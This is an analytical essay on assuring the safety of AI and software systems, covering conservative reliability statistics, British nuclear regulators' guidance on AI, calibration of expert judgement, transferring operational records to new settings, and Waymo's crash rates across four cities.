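For a simple device, "no relevant fault" has a clear meaning. A safety system that brakes when its laser scanner detects a fixed obstacle might be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. Bishop and colleagues think a high *c* could be reasonable for such a system in a factory or a mine, but not for the control software of a car on public roads.

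A neural network that recognises pedestrians would have a failure probability of zero only if it were right for every combination of clothing, light and posture in its operational profile. Salako and Muhammad treat a perfect classifier as impossible, because even the best pedestrian detectors have kept making errors in large comparisons.

The assessor can instead give the probability that *p* is below some small limit, as in the examples with cars. This works almost as well over a short period, but eventually the limit keeps the worst case from improving. If the assessor says only that *p* is probably below one in 1,000, the worst case is still that *p* is exactly one in 1,000 even after a billion trials without a failure, which Bishop and colleagues acknowledge is absurd. To avoid this, developers have to keep collecting other evidence, such as simulation results, that justifies a lower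 limit.

Another option is to base the prior on a simple safety system that watches over the network. The study by Zhao and colleagues relies on this idea for much of its case for a strong prior. But the combination's failure rate depends on which mistakes the network makes. Retraining changes those mistakes, so a safety system that catches every mistake made by one version may miss some made by the next.

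### When trials are not independent

Like the 3/*n* bound, the formulas assume independent trials with the same chance of failure, but in real driving, similar conditions persist over many trips. A car might complete thousands of trips in a dry summer, but the operator would learn little from them about how it handles ice. Bishop and colleagues add that a single test car can't sample every region where a future fleet will drive, so the assumption is least reliable at the beginning, when the bootstrapping argument depends on it most.

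Salako and Muhammad examined what happens when an assessor is not certain that trials are independent. Confidence at first grows with the number of failure-free trials, but after a long enough run it begins to fall, and in the worst case it eventually approaches zero. This is because a longer run makes it more plausible that the system has been in an easy stretch where failures are very rare, and that its overall failure rate is still too high. If the assessor has only slight doubt about independence and a strong prior, the results stay close to the simple formula's for longer.

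A software update or a new environment can change *p*. The old record then counts in full only if the assessor can show that the change did not make the system less safe. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the conservative method to cases where this is only probable.

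## Knowledge of the design and the skill of people

In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Cutting the power releases the rods, which fall into the core and stop the reaction. Suppose one reactor's rods have dropped correctly 500 times. An engineer can use that record alone to estimate how often they will fail under the same conditions. An engineer who knows how the rods work can also predict how they will behave in some new conditions. The rods should still drop if the whole site loses power, even if that has never happened, because they need no power to fall. But they could stick if the channels they fall through have become distorted, and 500 drops through straight channels are no evidence that they won't.

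Engineers who understand how a system works can explain why it has succeeded and predict when it should fail. Their explanation may be wrong, but they can at least use it to decide what to check before they rely on an old record in new conditions. Much of this knowledge has not been written down and is held only by the people who design, operate and assess the system, so its value depends on their skill.

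### Evidence about the process and the product

Confidence in a design can come from process evidence, such as records showing that qualified engineers followed a recognised standard and reviewed one another's work, or from product evidence, such as an analysis of the finished code.

Good processes produce better systems on average, but any particular system may be an exception. ONR (2021), a research report on AI written for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the example of having separate teams write different versions of a program. This tends to improve reliability, but someone still has to evaluate whether it improved a specific system, and by how much. The report also says that the experts who write standards rely on their experience of systems they have assessed, and that the reasons for their choices often go unrecorded. Without those reasons, it is hard to work out what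 an equivalent standard for AI should require.

ONR asks for both kinds of evidence when safety depends on software. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, sets out a justification with two "legs":

- *Production excellence* means that the makers used good practice to avoid errors, to find and remove those they made, and to make the system tolerate any that remain. They need a suitable quality management system and a test programme that checks every function.
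- *Independent confidence-building* means that people independent of the supplier examine the finished software thoroughly. They also check how the makers designed it and whether the tests were adequate, preferably using different methods from the makers'.

Extra strength in one leg can reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound. If the independent team finds many faults, that is evidence of a poor production process, so the plant's operator has to correct the faults, re-examine the process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. If the makers used a technique to compensate for a weakness in production, the independent team can't simply repeat it and count it again, but could, for example, analyse the code with a different tool.

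The value of a second leg depends on how far it can catch faults that the first leg misses. Like separately written versions of a program, the two legs can fail together. For example, if both teams worked from the same mistaken requirement, both could miss the resulting fault. The 2021 report found that ONR's guidance was unclear about whether each leg should establish fitness for purpose by itself, or production excellence establishes only that the process and its documents were good. On the second reading, nearly all the direct evidence about the product comes from the independent team.

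Even if both legs are sound, they support only a limited claim. ONR generally allows an operator to claim no better than about three failures in ten demands for a computer-based system unless the operator gives a fuller justification. Even then, the best claim ONR currently considers justifiable for a single computer-based safety system is one failure in 10,000 demands. Testers could check that figure directly, but they would need about 46,000 statistically chosen tests without a failure to reach 99 per cent confidence.

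### Why trained networks weaken both legs

The consultancy Adelard examined how this approach applies to AI in two reports that ONR published together as ONR-RRR-133. In the main report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), Adelard expects AI systems to need the same two legs but finds problems with each.

Production excellence normally works by stages, with engineers turning requirements into a design and the design into code. Each stage lets them find mistakes made in the one before. With a trained network, the developers choose the data and the training method, and training produces millions or billions of numerical weights. No engineer chose the value of any particular weight, so a reviewer can't trace a requirement to the part of the network that meets it. Even if the developers followed every recommended practice, that is weaker evidence than it would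 be for ordinary software. Recommended practice also changes quickly, because much AI development is still experimental.

A neural network can also be harder to check independently than a conventional program. If a conventional program raises an alarm above 300 degrees, an inspector who reads the code and sees a single threshold can predict from a few tests how it will respond at every temperature. A network that classifies photographs may be right about two similar pictures and wrong about one in between, so the inspector can't predict its behaviour between tests with the same confidence. Static analysis can still show that the program running the network won't crash, but not that the network recognises what it should.

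An engineer can often correct one line of conventional code and predict what else will change, but Adelard say that retraining a neural network to correct one error can alter its behaviour on all inputs, including those it previously handled well. They say that predicting these effects is infeasible for all but the simplest models.

Developers still know something about why a network works. They know what data they used and which conditions those data cover. Simpler models, such as decision trees, are easier to follow. The 2021 report distinguishes understanding why a system took an action from being able to predict its next one. An explanation produced after each decision could help an operator find the cause of a mistake without helping anyone predict where the next one will occur. The second of the two reports, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), raises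 a similar doubt about the written reasoning that some models produce. This reasoning may show the real grounds for a decision, or it may only be a series of steps that people can inspect.

Adelard conclude that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, except in the simplest applications, but they do not rule out using one on a nuclear site. Operators must, under British law, reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and an unreliable robot that keeps people out of a radioactive area might reduce risk overall. The justification for using it then has to cover the whole system, including the people and conventional devices that limit the harm from the AI's mistakes.

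Their route map starts with uses that have little effect on safety, such as predicting when parts need maintenance, and leaves fully autonomous control until later. They treat failures that nobody would notice as more serious than obvious ones, even when both have the same effect on safety functions. They also suggest replacing the two legs with claims about specific properties, each with its own evidence. That seems sensible for AI, because an assessor would have to say what following a given practice is supposed to establish.

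In March 2026 the consultants judged that the nuclear industry was still early in the first of the route map's three phases. Two months later, ONR (2026) published the results of a seven-month project in which regulators and companies explored how to assure AI for computer vision and data classification. The findings come from ONR's discussions of two applications, so they are evidence of what regulators might accept but not of how safely the systems would perform.

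### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even where engineers understand a system, their documents may leave out what matters. In the keynote lecture *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) retells a case about a computer-controlled chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer was required to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The system engineers meant quantities such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the term to mean settings such as the position of a valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve that added catalyst, so the program left it open and the reactor overheated. Checking the code against the programmers' specification would have found nothing wrong, because the program met the requirement as they understood it.

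Shaw also describes a visit to a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. The operators could now see data from the whole plant, but they had less control over it than managers had expected. Experienced operators had been noticing trouble early while walking around the plant, from a new smell or a change of sound, which the data did not include. An assessor who studied only the plant's instruments and procedures would have missed one reason for its good record, and might have expected the record to continue after the operators moved indoors.

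Such knowledge leaves only faint traces in documents, and Shaw calls these traces its digital shadow. AI models learn from those documents, so they may reproduce what engineers wrote without the reasons behind it. This matters for assurance when developers use a model to write software or draft its safety case.

To keep track of what people do know, Shaw proposes attaching *credentials* to software. A credential is a set of entries, each recording an attribute, its value, how credible the value is and its provenance, meaning where it came from. Shaw's example concerns latency, the time a system takes to respond:

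| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | At most 10 ms | 90% of the time | Requirement |
| Latency | A probability distribution | High | Model prediction |
| Latency | 8 ± 2 ms | High | Benchmark |
| Latency | 9 ± 5 ms | Low | Observed |
| Latency | Risky interactions | Medium | Human judgement |

A conventional specification would probably contain only the first row. The other rows show that the benchmark looks good, that observed times vary more, and that someone is worried about interactions that nobody has measured. Keeping these entries separate lets a reviewer ask why they differ. If engineers later change the benchmark, the provenance column shows which entry to update.

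The format has no column for the conditions under which someone obtained a value. The benchmark and the observed times might come from different equipment or workloads, so users would need to record those conditions under provenance before applying the values elsewhere. The format also doesn't explain how to decide whether credibility is "high" or "medium". That remains a matter of judgement, which Shaw wants to make easier with a catalogue of assurance techniques listing their costs, coverage and rigour.

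### Whether the decision-makers understand

Complete records are of limited use if the person approving the system doesn't understand it. ONR requires nuclear operators to demonstrate that they understand the hazards of their sites, and they are supposed to do this with a safety case. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that producing a safety case can become a substitute for understanding it, especially when software writes much of the text.

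One reason is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people often believe they understand a complicated thing until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A reviewer who has read a clear, consistent safety case may feel the same way, and discover how weak their understanding is only when asked what would happen if one assumption were false.

Bloomfield proposes two documents. An *Understanding Basis* would contain the argument that the people involved understand enough for a particular decision, such as approving a change, along with the evidence, the simplifications in their models and the remaining doubts. In a *Personal Understanding Statement*, each participant would explain what they understand and why it is sufficient for their role, so that others could challenge it. Simplifications would be acceptable if they were true enough for the purpose. For example, an engineer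 can use a model that ignores air resistance but should know when air resistance would change the answer.

The tests Bloomfield suggests may be more valuable than the documents, because a fluent writer could presumably produce a convincing statement without much understanding. In these tests, reviewers might have to find the flaw in a plausible argument generated by software, retell a formal argument as a coherent story, or defend their conclusion without the software's help. Bloomfield also recommends "designed friction", meaning deliberate pauses and questions that stop reviewers from simply accepting an automated result.

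Bloomfield describes the work as preliminary, with trials still to come. These would need to measure the burden as well as the benefit, and check whether reviewers who pass such tests make better decisions. It isn't enough for the parts of an account to agree, because people tend to fit a new kind of failure into ideas they already have. Bloomfield therefore wants assessors to record signs that the accepted explanation no longer fits, including their own unease.

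### What practitioners rely on

Researchers had proposed many ways to assess confidence in an assurance case but had little evidence about which ones people use. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had written, reviewed or otherwise contributed to cases for real industrial systems. The researchers recruited participants by email from their own professional networks, looking for experience in a range of industries. One interviewer asked everyone the same questions but could follow up on their answers. The researchers then labelled the themes in the transcripts.

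The most common methods were comparing the case with checklists, searching for defeaters, and having the case reviewed, often by peers. None of these requires putting a number on confidence. Participants preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. They said the obstacles to assessing confidence included extra work, poor guidance, subjective results, and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted.

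The concern about work is understandable because an analyst may have to supply many values. In one numerical method that Diemert and colleagues describe, the analyst gives two values for each item at the bottom of the argument, each link, and each claim that rests on others. A single claim supported by ten items would require 42 values.

The interviews covered nineteen people from the researchers' own contacts. Such a sample can't show what proportion of the industry uses each method, and people who know one another may have learned the same habits. The interviews are better evidence of why competent people might avoid a method. The popularity of peer review doesn't show that it finds the faults that matter, which depends on how good the reviewers' judgement is.

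### Testing expert judgement

One way to test experts is to compare their predictions with what happens. In the 1970s, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven prominent geotechnical engineers how much higher a test embankment could go before the clay beneath it failed. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. When the embankment failed, the true height lay outside all seven ranges. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and their errors had been independent, this would happen on average once in 128 such experiments. Their errors were probably not independent, because the engineers had similar training and used similar theories. A panel of such experts may therefore offer less protection than a panel of the same size whose errors are independent.

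The engineers' ranges were badly *calibrated*. An expert is well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration is separate from agreement, because even if the master's students in the experiment that Graydon and Holloway examined had given identical ratings every time, those ratings could still all have been wrong.

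Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that gives more influence to experts who do well on questions with known answers. It works as follows:

1. Analysts choose questions from the experts' field whose answers they know or will soon know, but the experts don't.
2. For each question, every expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the answer 90 per cent of the time.
3. The analysts score each expert on calibration and on how informative the ranges are, because anyone can be right by giving enormous ranges.
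4. They multiply the two scores to get a weight, usually ignore experts whose calibration is too poor, and combine the remaining experts' answers to the questions of real interest.

For example, if a well-calibrated expert gives ranges for 20 questions, about 18 of the true answers should fall inside them. If only 10 did, the analysts could be nearly certain that the expert was overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 140,000 attempts.

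In 2017, Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies that had used the method. They set the weights using some of the questions with known answers and tested them on the rest. On a measure combining calibration and informativeness, the weighted answers beat a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. Most of the advantage came from narrower ranges. The weighted answers were somewhat less well calibrated than the simple average on the test questions, so an assessor who mainly fears overconfidence might still prefer the average.

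The method also assumes that skill on the known questions carries over to the unknown ones. This is plausible if both concern failures of similar valves, but much less certain if the known questions are about conventional software and the unknown ones are about a neural network whose failures nobody has studied.

### When experience produces skill

Experience helps some experts much more than others. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that people develop skilled intuition only if the situation contains regular signs of what will happen and they get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Shaw's plant operators probably met both conditions. An operator who thought a pump sounded like it was failing could look at it and soon find out.

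Someone who approves safety systems may never find out whether their judgements were sound. Suppose an assessor approves 50 systems during a career, each of which has to act once a year for 20 years, making 1,000 demands in total. The assessor believes that each system fails once in 10,000 demands. If that is correct, there is about a 90 per cent chance of no failures. If the systems are ten times worse, there is still a 37 per cent chance of none. A career without failures is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely for an assessor who is right as for one who is wrong by a factor of ten. Any failure may come years after the decision, and its cause may be something the assessor never examined.

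Assessors can get faster feedback by practising on systems with known faults, including planted ones. This would show which assessors find the faults and whether the more confident ones find more. Bloomfield's idea of giving reviewers plausible but flawed arguments would be a practical exercise of this kind. But planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and success with familiar faults is weak evidence that an assessor would find an entirely new type.

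### Establishing the assessors' competence

Nuclear regulation deals with this partly by adding another layer of review. For the most important computer-based systems, ONR expects suitably qualified people to check whether the independent team's methods were adequate, and these people must be independent of that team. This guards against one team's mistakes, but it requires more experts. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported a shortage of such experts in Britain's civil and defence nuclear sectors, with an ageing workforce and reliance on outside consultants.

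AI adds to what operators need to know. Adelard lists the skills that operators of nuclear AI systems would need, including knowledge of how AI fails and the ability to judge data. Operators should also, in a sense, be able to do the AI's task themselves or with conventional tools. This standard is demanding, and it becomes harder to meet as the AI takes over the work that keeps people in practice. Nobody could meet it where the AI does something no person can do.

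Outside the nuclear industry, buyers of AI assurance have had few ways to tell a good assessor from a bad one. The British government addressed this in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025. It considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use and accrediting whole firms, and favoured starting with the professionals. It planned to form a group of interested organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work out what access to information assessors need. Access matters because even a competent assessor can't examine training data that a developer refuses to share.

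Six months later, ONR-RRR-133 still listed the competences needed to operate nuclear AI systems as a subject for research. Once a profession has agreed on a list of competences, it can test whether candidates know the material. It would also have to compare certified assessors' verdicts with known faults, or with what later happened in service, to establish that they judge systems more accurately.

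## Conditions for carrying a record over to a new context

A hospital that buys a delivery robot because it worked well at another hospital is relying on an argument with three steps:

1. The robot did well in hospital A.
2. Hospital B is like A in the respects that matter.
3. So the robot will do well in hospital B.

The robot's record supports only the first step. The second step needs its own evidence, but people often assume it holds because the two places look alike.

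### Evidence that two places are alike

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, describes a case in which the second step failed. A project in Tamil Nadu, India, combined feeding, health care and nutrition lessons for pregnant mothers, in areas with a rural population of about 9 million. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes there. A project in Bangladesh copied the approach. After six years, Save the Children found malnutrition just as common in the project areas as in areas without the project, although carers in the project areas knew more about looking after children.

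Cartwright distinguishes "it works somewhere", which a good trial can establish, from "it will work for us". The second claim requires the same causes to operate in the new place, along with their *support factors*, the other things a cause needs to have its effect. In Bangladesh the lessons did reach the carers, so at least part of the problem lay between what the carers knew and how well the children ate. The delivery robot's support factors might include wide corridors and staff who keep doorways clear. They are probably missing from Hospital A's record because they were always there.

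Official guidance often tells people to look for a setting similar to the one in the study. Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, argues that researchers run randomised trials because they don't know all the factors that matter, so they can't easily judge whether another setting shares them. Similarity can matter less when people understand why something works. A magnet tested in a laboratory will attract iron almost anywhere. The Heimlich manoeuvre can clear a blocked airway in almost anyone because human bodies share the structures it depends on. Even then, someone has to check that the other factors needed for the effect are present in the new setting and that nothing there overwhelms it.

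Checking the second step can seem to require the knowledge that the record was meant to supply. If hospital B has to run the robot for a year to find out whether B resembles hospital A, it no longer needs A's record. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*, as Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of a process where an important difference is likely. For example, aflatoxins cause liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice, and testing them on people would be unethical. Researchers instead compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Rats were therefore the better model for humans, and researchers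 could establish this without tracing the whole process in people.

A driverless car company could test its software in a new city with a person at the wheel and compare how often it misses a pedestrian there with how often it does so in cities where the company already drives. Missed detections are much more common than crashes, so comparing them takes far fewer miles. This test would not measure whether other drivers in the new city behave differently.

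How similar the two contexts must be also depends on the conclusion being drawn. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, observes that Steel and Cartwright mostly aim at modest conclusions, such as that a treatment will have some effect in the new population. Predicting the size of the effect takes stronger assumptions, which are harder to support. Safety claims usually need these stronger assumptions because they include a numerical failure rate.

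### When only the mix of situations changes

The easiest case is one in which B contains the same situations as A in different proportions. Suppose the robot fails in 1 of every 1,000 hard situations, such as a crowded corridor, and in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary ones. If 5 per cent of situations in A are hard, its overall failure rate there is

0.05 × 1/1,000 + 0.95 × 1/100,000 ≈ 6 in 100,000

If 20 per cent are hard in B, the rate there is

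0.20 × 1/1,000 + 0.80 × 1/100,000 ≈ 21 in 100,000

The robot fails about 3.5 times as often in B, although the robot itself has not changed. This calculation, called *reweighting*, combines the failure rates from A with the shares from B.

An owner who knows only the robot's total failure rate in A can still set a limit for B. Hard situations are four times as common in B, and ordinary ones are slightly less common, so the overall rate can't be more than four times as high. If 3,000 clean situations in A support a limit of 0.1 per cent, the limit in B is 0.4 per cent. In general, if *pᵢ* is the share of situation *i* in A and *qᵢ* its share in B,

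rate in B ≤ rate in A × the largest value of *qᵢ*/*pᵢ*

All of this assumes that each kind of situation is equally hard in both places. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) examines when such an assumption is legitimate. In its example, researchers measure a treatment's effect on each age group in Los Angeles and want to predict its average effect in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can weight the Los Angeles effect for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

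Suppose the researchers had recorded language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't affect the treatment but tends to go with age. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers just learn languages younger, the Los Angeles average already applies, and reweighting by skill would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older and skill depends on age in the same way in both cities, the researchers may need to reweight. The recorded data could be the same in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that the right calculation depends on what causes the difference between the cities, which researchers can't learn from statistics alone. They draw diagrams that mark every mechanism that might differ between two places, so that a reviewer can challenge any mechanism left unmarked.

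A driverless car's record could mislead if it sorted crashes by hour when the real difficulty was darkness. At 5 p.m. in December, it is still light in Phoenix but dark in Seattle, so the 5 p.m. crash rate from Phoenix would be wrong for Seattle, and reweighting the hours would not correct it.

Categories can also be too broad. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the example of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. If 90 per cent of a user's questions resembled the first test and the rest the second, the model would get about 87 per cent right. With the opposite mix it would get about 59 per cent, so "reading questions" is not a useful category. Even a category containing a single question may be too broad. In research that Zhao cites, changing the format of prompts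 but not their meaning altered the accuracy of another older model by up to 76 percentage points. Two groups of users who ask the same questions equally often could therefore see different failure rates if they format their prompts differently.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, objects that such strategies need so much information about the new population that researchers could work out the effect from that information alone. This is less of a problem for the mix of situations, because counting crowded corridors in hospital B is much easier than waiting for the robot to fail there, but it is a serious problem for the assumption that crowded corridors are equally hard for the robot in both hospitals, which is difficult to test without running it in B.

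### New situations and changed difficulty

Reweighting gives the wrong answer if the difficulty of a situation changes, and no answer for situations that never occurred in A. The same robot shows how large the errors can be. In each row, 20 per cent of situations in B are hard:

| What else is different in B | Failures per 100,000 situations | Prediction from reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 21 |
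| The robot fails twice as often in hard situations | 41 | 21 |
| 1% of situations are of a new kind, in which the robot fails 1 time in 10 | 121 | None for the new kind |

In the last row, the new situations replace some of the ordinary ones. They make up 1 per cent of the total but cause more than four-fifths of the failures. The formula for the limit also fails here, because the new situations' share in A is zero, so the ratio has no upper limit.

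Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to tell these problems apart. One of their examples is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it was right 70 per cent of the time there but only 61 per cent of the time in Maryland. Their method first compares the model's performance on the kinds of people who are common in both states. It then divides the drop into three parts, each with a different remedy:

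- Maryland may have more of the people whom the model already found difficult. Developers can refit the model, giving those people more weight.
- Similar people may have different chances of having a job in the two states. Developers may need new data from Maryland, or a variable that explains the difference.
- Maryland may have kinds of people who were rare or absent in West Virginia. Developers can survey those groups.

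The method needs some known outcomes from Maryland, so it can't replace a trial there. It can make a small trial more useful, because an assessor learns why performance fell as well as by how much. Performance can fall sharply for a small group even when the average changes little, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes looking for such groups before trying to explain the change.

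The more likely problem depends on the kind of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y\|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that people label images fairly consistently, so the main change for an image model in a new setting is a different mix of images. Tables of personal or business records often lack important variables, so the same entries can correspond to different outcomes in different places. Data from one place may then be of little use for predicting outcomes in another.

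### When B is probably no worse than A

Assessors are often fairly confident, but not certain, that a new setting is no more dangerous than the old one. According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026), assessors tend either to reuse the old record in full or to discard it. The paper proposes giving the record partial credit using conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's beliefs.

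In the paper's example, a driverless car has worked in one city in winter (A) and will now work there in summer (B). The car itself stays the same. The assessor holds three beliefs:

- There is an 80 per cent chance that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- There is an 80 per cent chance that it fails in at most one in 10,000 summer scenarios.
- There is a 90 per cent chance that its failure probability in summer is no higher than in winter.

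The claim is that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. If the failure probabilities are *x*ₐ in winter and *x*ᵦ in summer, the chance of *n*ₐ clean winter scenarios and *n*ᵦ clean summer ones is

(1 − *x*ₐ)^*n*ₐ × (1 − *x*ᵦ)^*n*ᵦ

The method uses this to update every prior that fits the three beliefs, and takes the lowest resulting confidence in the claim. After 200 clean summer scenarios, this confidence is 84.4 per cent with no winter record and about 89.9 per cent with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao calculate that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

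Extra winter driving adds less and less confidence in the summer claim. Before any driving, the beliefs allow a 20 per cent chance that the car fails that claim. This could consist of a 10 per cent chance that the car is equally bad in both seasons and a 10 per cent chance that it is safe in winter and bad only in summer. Clean winter driving counts against only the first possibility. Even if it ruled that out completely, the probability that the claim is true would be no higher than 80/90, or about 89 per cent, until the car had driven in summer.

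The published percentages seem too high for the stated beliefs. With no winter record, those beliefs permit a prior with an 80 per cent chance that the summer failure rate is one in 10,000 and a 20 per cent chance that it is just above one in 1,000. After 200 clean summer scenarios, this prior gives 82.7 per cent, below the supposed minimum of 84.4. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios, the even split described above gives about 86 per cent instead of 89.9. The exchange rate of 1,000 to 120 is therefore best treated as an illustration, though the reason for the levelling off still holds.

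The 90 per cent belief also needs better support. The paper bases it on adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, making up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, but gives no calculation that leads from these shares to 90 per cent. If the shares were exact and each kind of scenario were equally dangerous in both seasons, summer would certainly be no worse, and the figure should be 100 per cent. The doubt is about whether the danger of each kind of scenario changes between seasons, which the shares don't measure. With the robot's failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, summer would be worse if its adverse scenarios were more than about 55 per cent more dangerous than winter's, which might happen if more children play near the road.

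The three researchers suggest basing the belief on a measure from *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025). The measure compares how often features such as weather and road type occur in a set of scenarios and in the intended setting, and gives a range instead of a single value. It would improve the comparison of the two mixes, but an assessor would still need evidence about how dangerous rain is in each season.

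### Equivalence rules in practice

Engineers and regulators already have rules for using one system's record to support another's approval. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, point out what several of these rules have in common, which is that part of the evidence comes from the successful operation of a different but related system. The rules differ in what has to stay the same:

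| Rule | What has to match | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Proven in use, in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems | The component, its configuration and its conditions of use | Conditions of use, if analysis and testing show that the differences are acceptable |
| Proven in use, in ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles | The product and its conditions of use, exactly or very nearly | Small changes, if engineers assess their effect on safety |
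| Substantial equivalence, for US medical devices | The intended use | The technology, if it raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness and the device is as safe and effective as the older one |
| Globally at least equivalent, in transport | The overall level of safety, which must be at least as good | The design, and how the risk is divided among hazards |

Proven in use is the closest to the three-step argument about the hospital robot, because it requires a record of nearly the same thing under nearly the same conditions. Those conditions are hard to specify for a trained network. Engineers can list the temperature range and voltage that affect a valve, but they may not know which features of a street affect a pedestrian detector.

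Substantial equivalence compares a new device with one already legally on the market. That older device may itself have reached the market through a similar comparison, so small differences can add up. If each device in a chain could be 5 per cent riskier than the one before without anyone noticing, then after ten steps a device could be 63 per cent riskier than the first.

The transport rule lets a new railway have more door injuries than the old one if a drop in collisions offsets them. That may be reasonable for the public as a whole, but it offers less protection to the passengers most likely to get caught in the doors.

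None of these rules determines how much the old record should count once some new evidence is available, which is the question the theorem addresses.

### When the system itself changes

Updating a system raises the same question as moving it to a new setting, because the record comes from the old version and the claim is about the new one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) uses safe operation before a change to support claims about safety after it. The paper's reason is that repeating extensive road tests for every new version or use of a driverless car seems unaffordable. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues) applies similar reasoning to a new system that people think is better than the old one. Both arguments depend on justifying the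 belief that the new version is no worse than the old one.

It isn't always obvious that a system has changed. Zhao points out that the record of a language model service depends on the model's weights, its standing instructions, the documents it retrieves, the filters on its output and how the service routes requests. A company could change any of these without changing the product's name. It could also change how it judges answers, and the measured failure rate might then change even though the service stayed the same. Zhao recommends recording the versions of both the service and the judging method, along with the changes that should trigger a new assessment.

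It is especially hard to justify believing that a retrained model is no worse than the old one, because retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input. Suppose a hospital's old model fails on 100 of 10,000 test cases and a retrained one fails on 80. Suppose also that staff had learned to catch 90 of the old model's 100 mistakes, and that 60 of the new model's 80 are on cases the old one got right. If staff don't expect these new mistakes, 60 could reach patients instead of 10, even though the new model fails less often. The staff's knowledge of the old model was a support factor, and the update made much of it useless. Comparing the two versions case by case would reveal the new mistakes, which their average failure rates don't show.

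Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for Dstl, list reasons to doubt that a changed machine-learning system is still safe. For example, developers may not be able to describe the change adequately or decide which test cases it requires. The report suggests more testing, limited use at first, staged release and a separate performance monitor. It also warns that leaving a system unchanged can be riskier than changing it if someone has found a critical flaw.

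Changing a system and its surroundings together is harder to justify than changing either alone. Waymo's expansion involved both a new vehicle and new cities. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the new vehicle is no worse than the old one in San Francisco, and 90 per cent sure that the new vehicle would do no worse in San Diego than in San Francisco. Each belief has a 10 per cent chance of being false, so the probability that both are true is at least 80 per cent. Being sure that the old vehicle would do no worse in San Diego would not be enough, because the new one might have a weakness there that the old one didn't. If the company first ran the new vehicle in San Francisco for long enough, its record there could replace the first belief, and the assessor would have to justify only the move.

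## What happened when AI systems moved to new places

Waymo opened its taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its crash records for each city are some of the best available evidence of how well an AI system's performance carries over to a new place.

### The same cars in four cities

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurers' research institute IIHS, compared the cities without relying on Waymo's own analysis. For *Rise of the machines*, they read the crash reports that driverless car companies had to file with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. They left out incidents that they judged a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. They compared Waymo's remaining crashes with human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways.

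Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68 per cent fewer, with a 95 per cent interval from 60 to 75. The results differ a lot between cities:

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | 76% fewer | 66–84% fewer |
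| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | 35% fewer | 4–58% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | 71% fewer | 37–89% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 1.9 | 3% more | 87% fewer to 3.7 times as many |

Teoh and colleagues give an interval only for the pooled result. The intervals for individual cities are calculated from each city's counts. They account for chance in the number of Waymo's crashes, but not for errors in the human crash rate or in judging which crashes to include.

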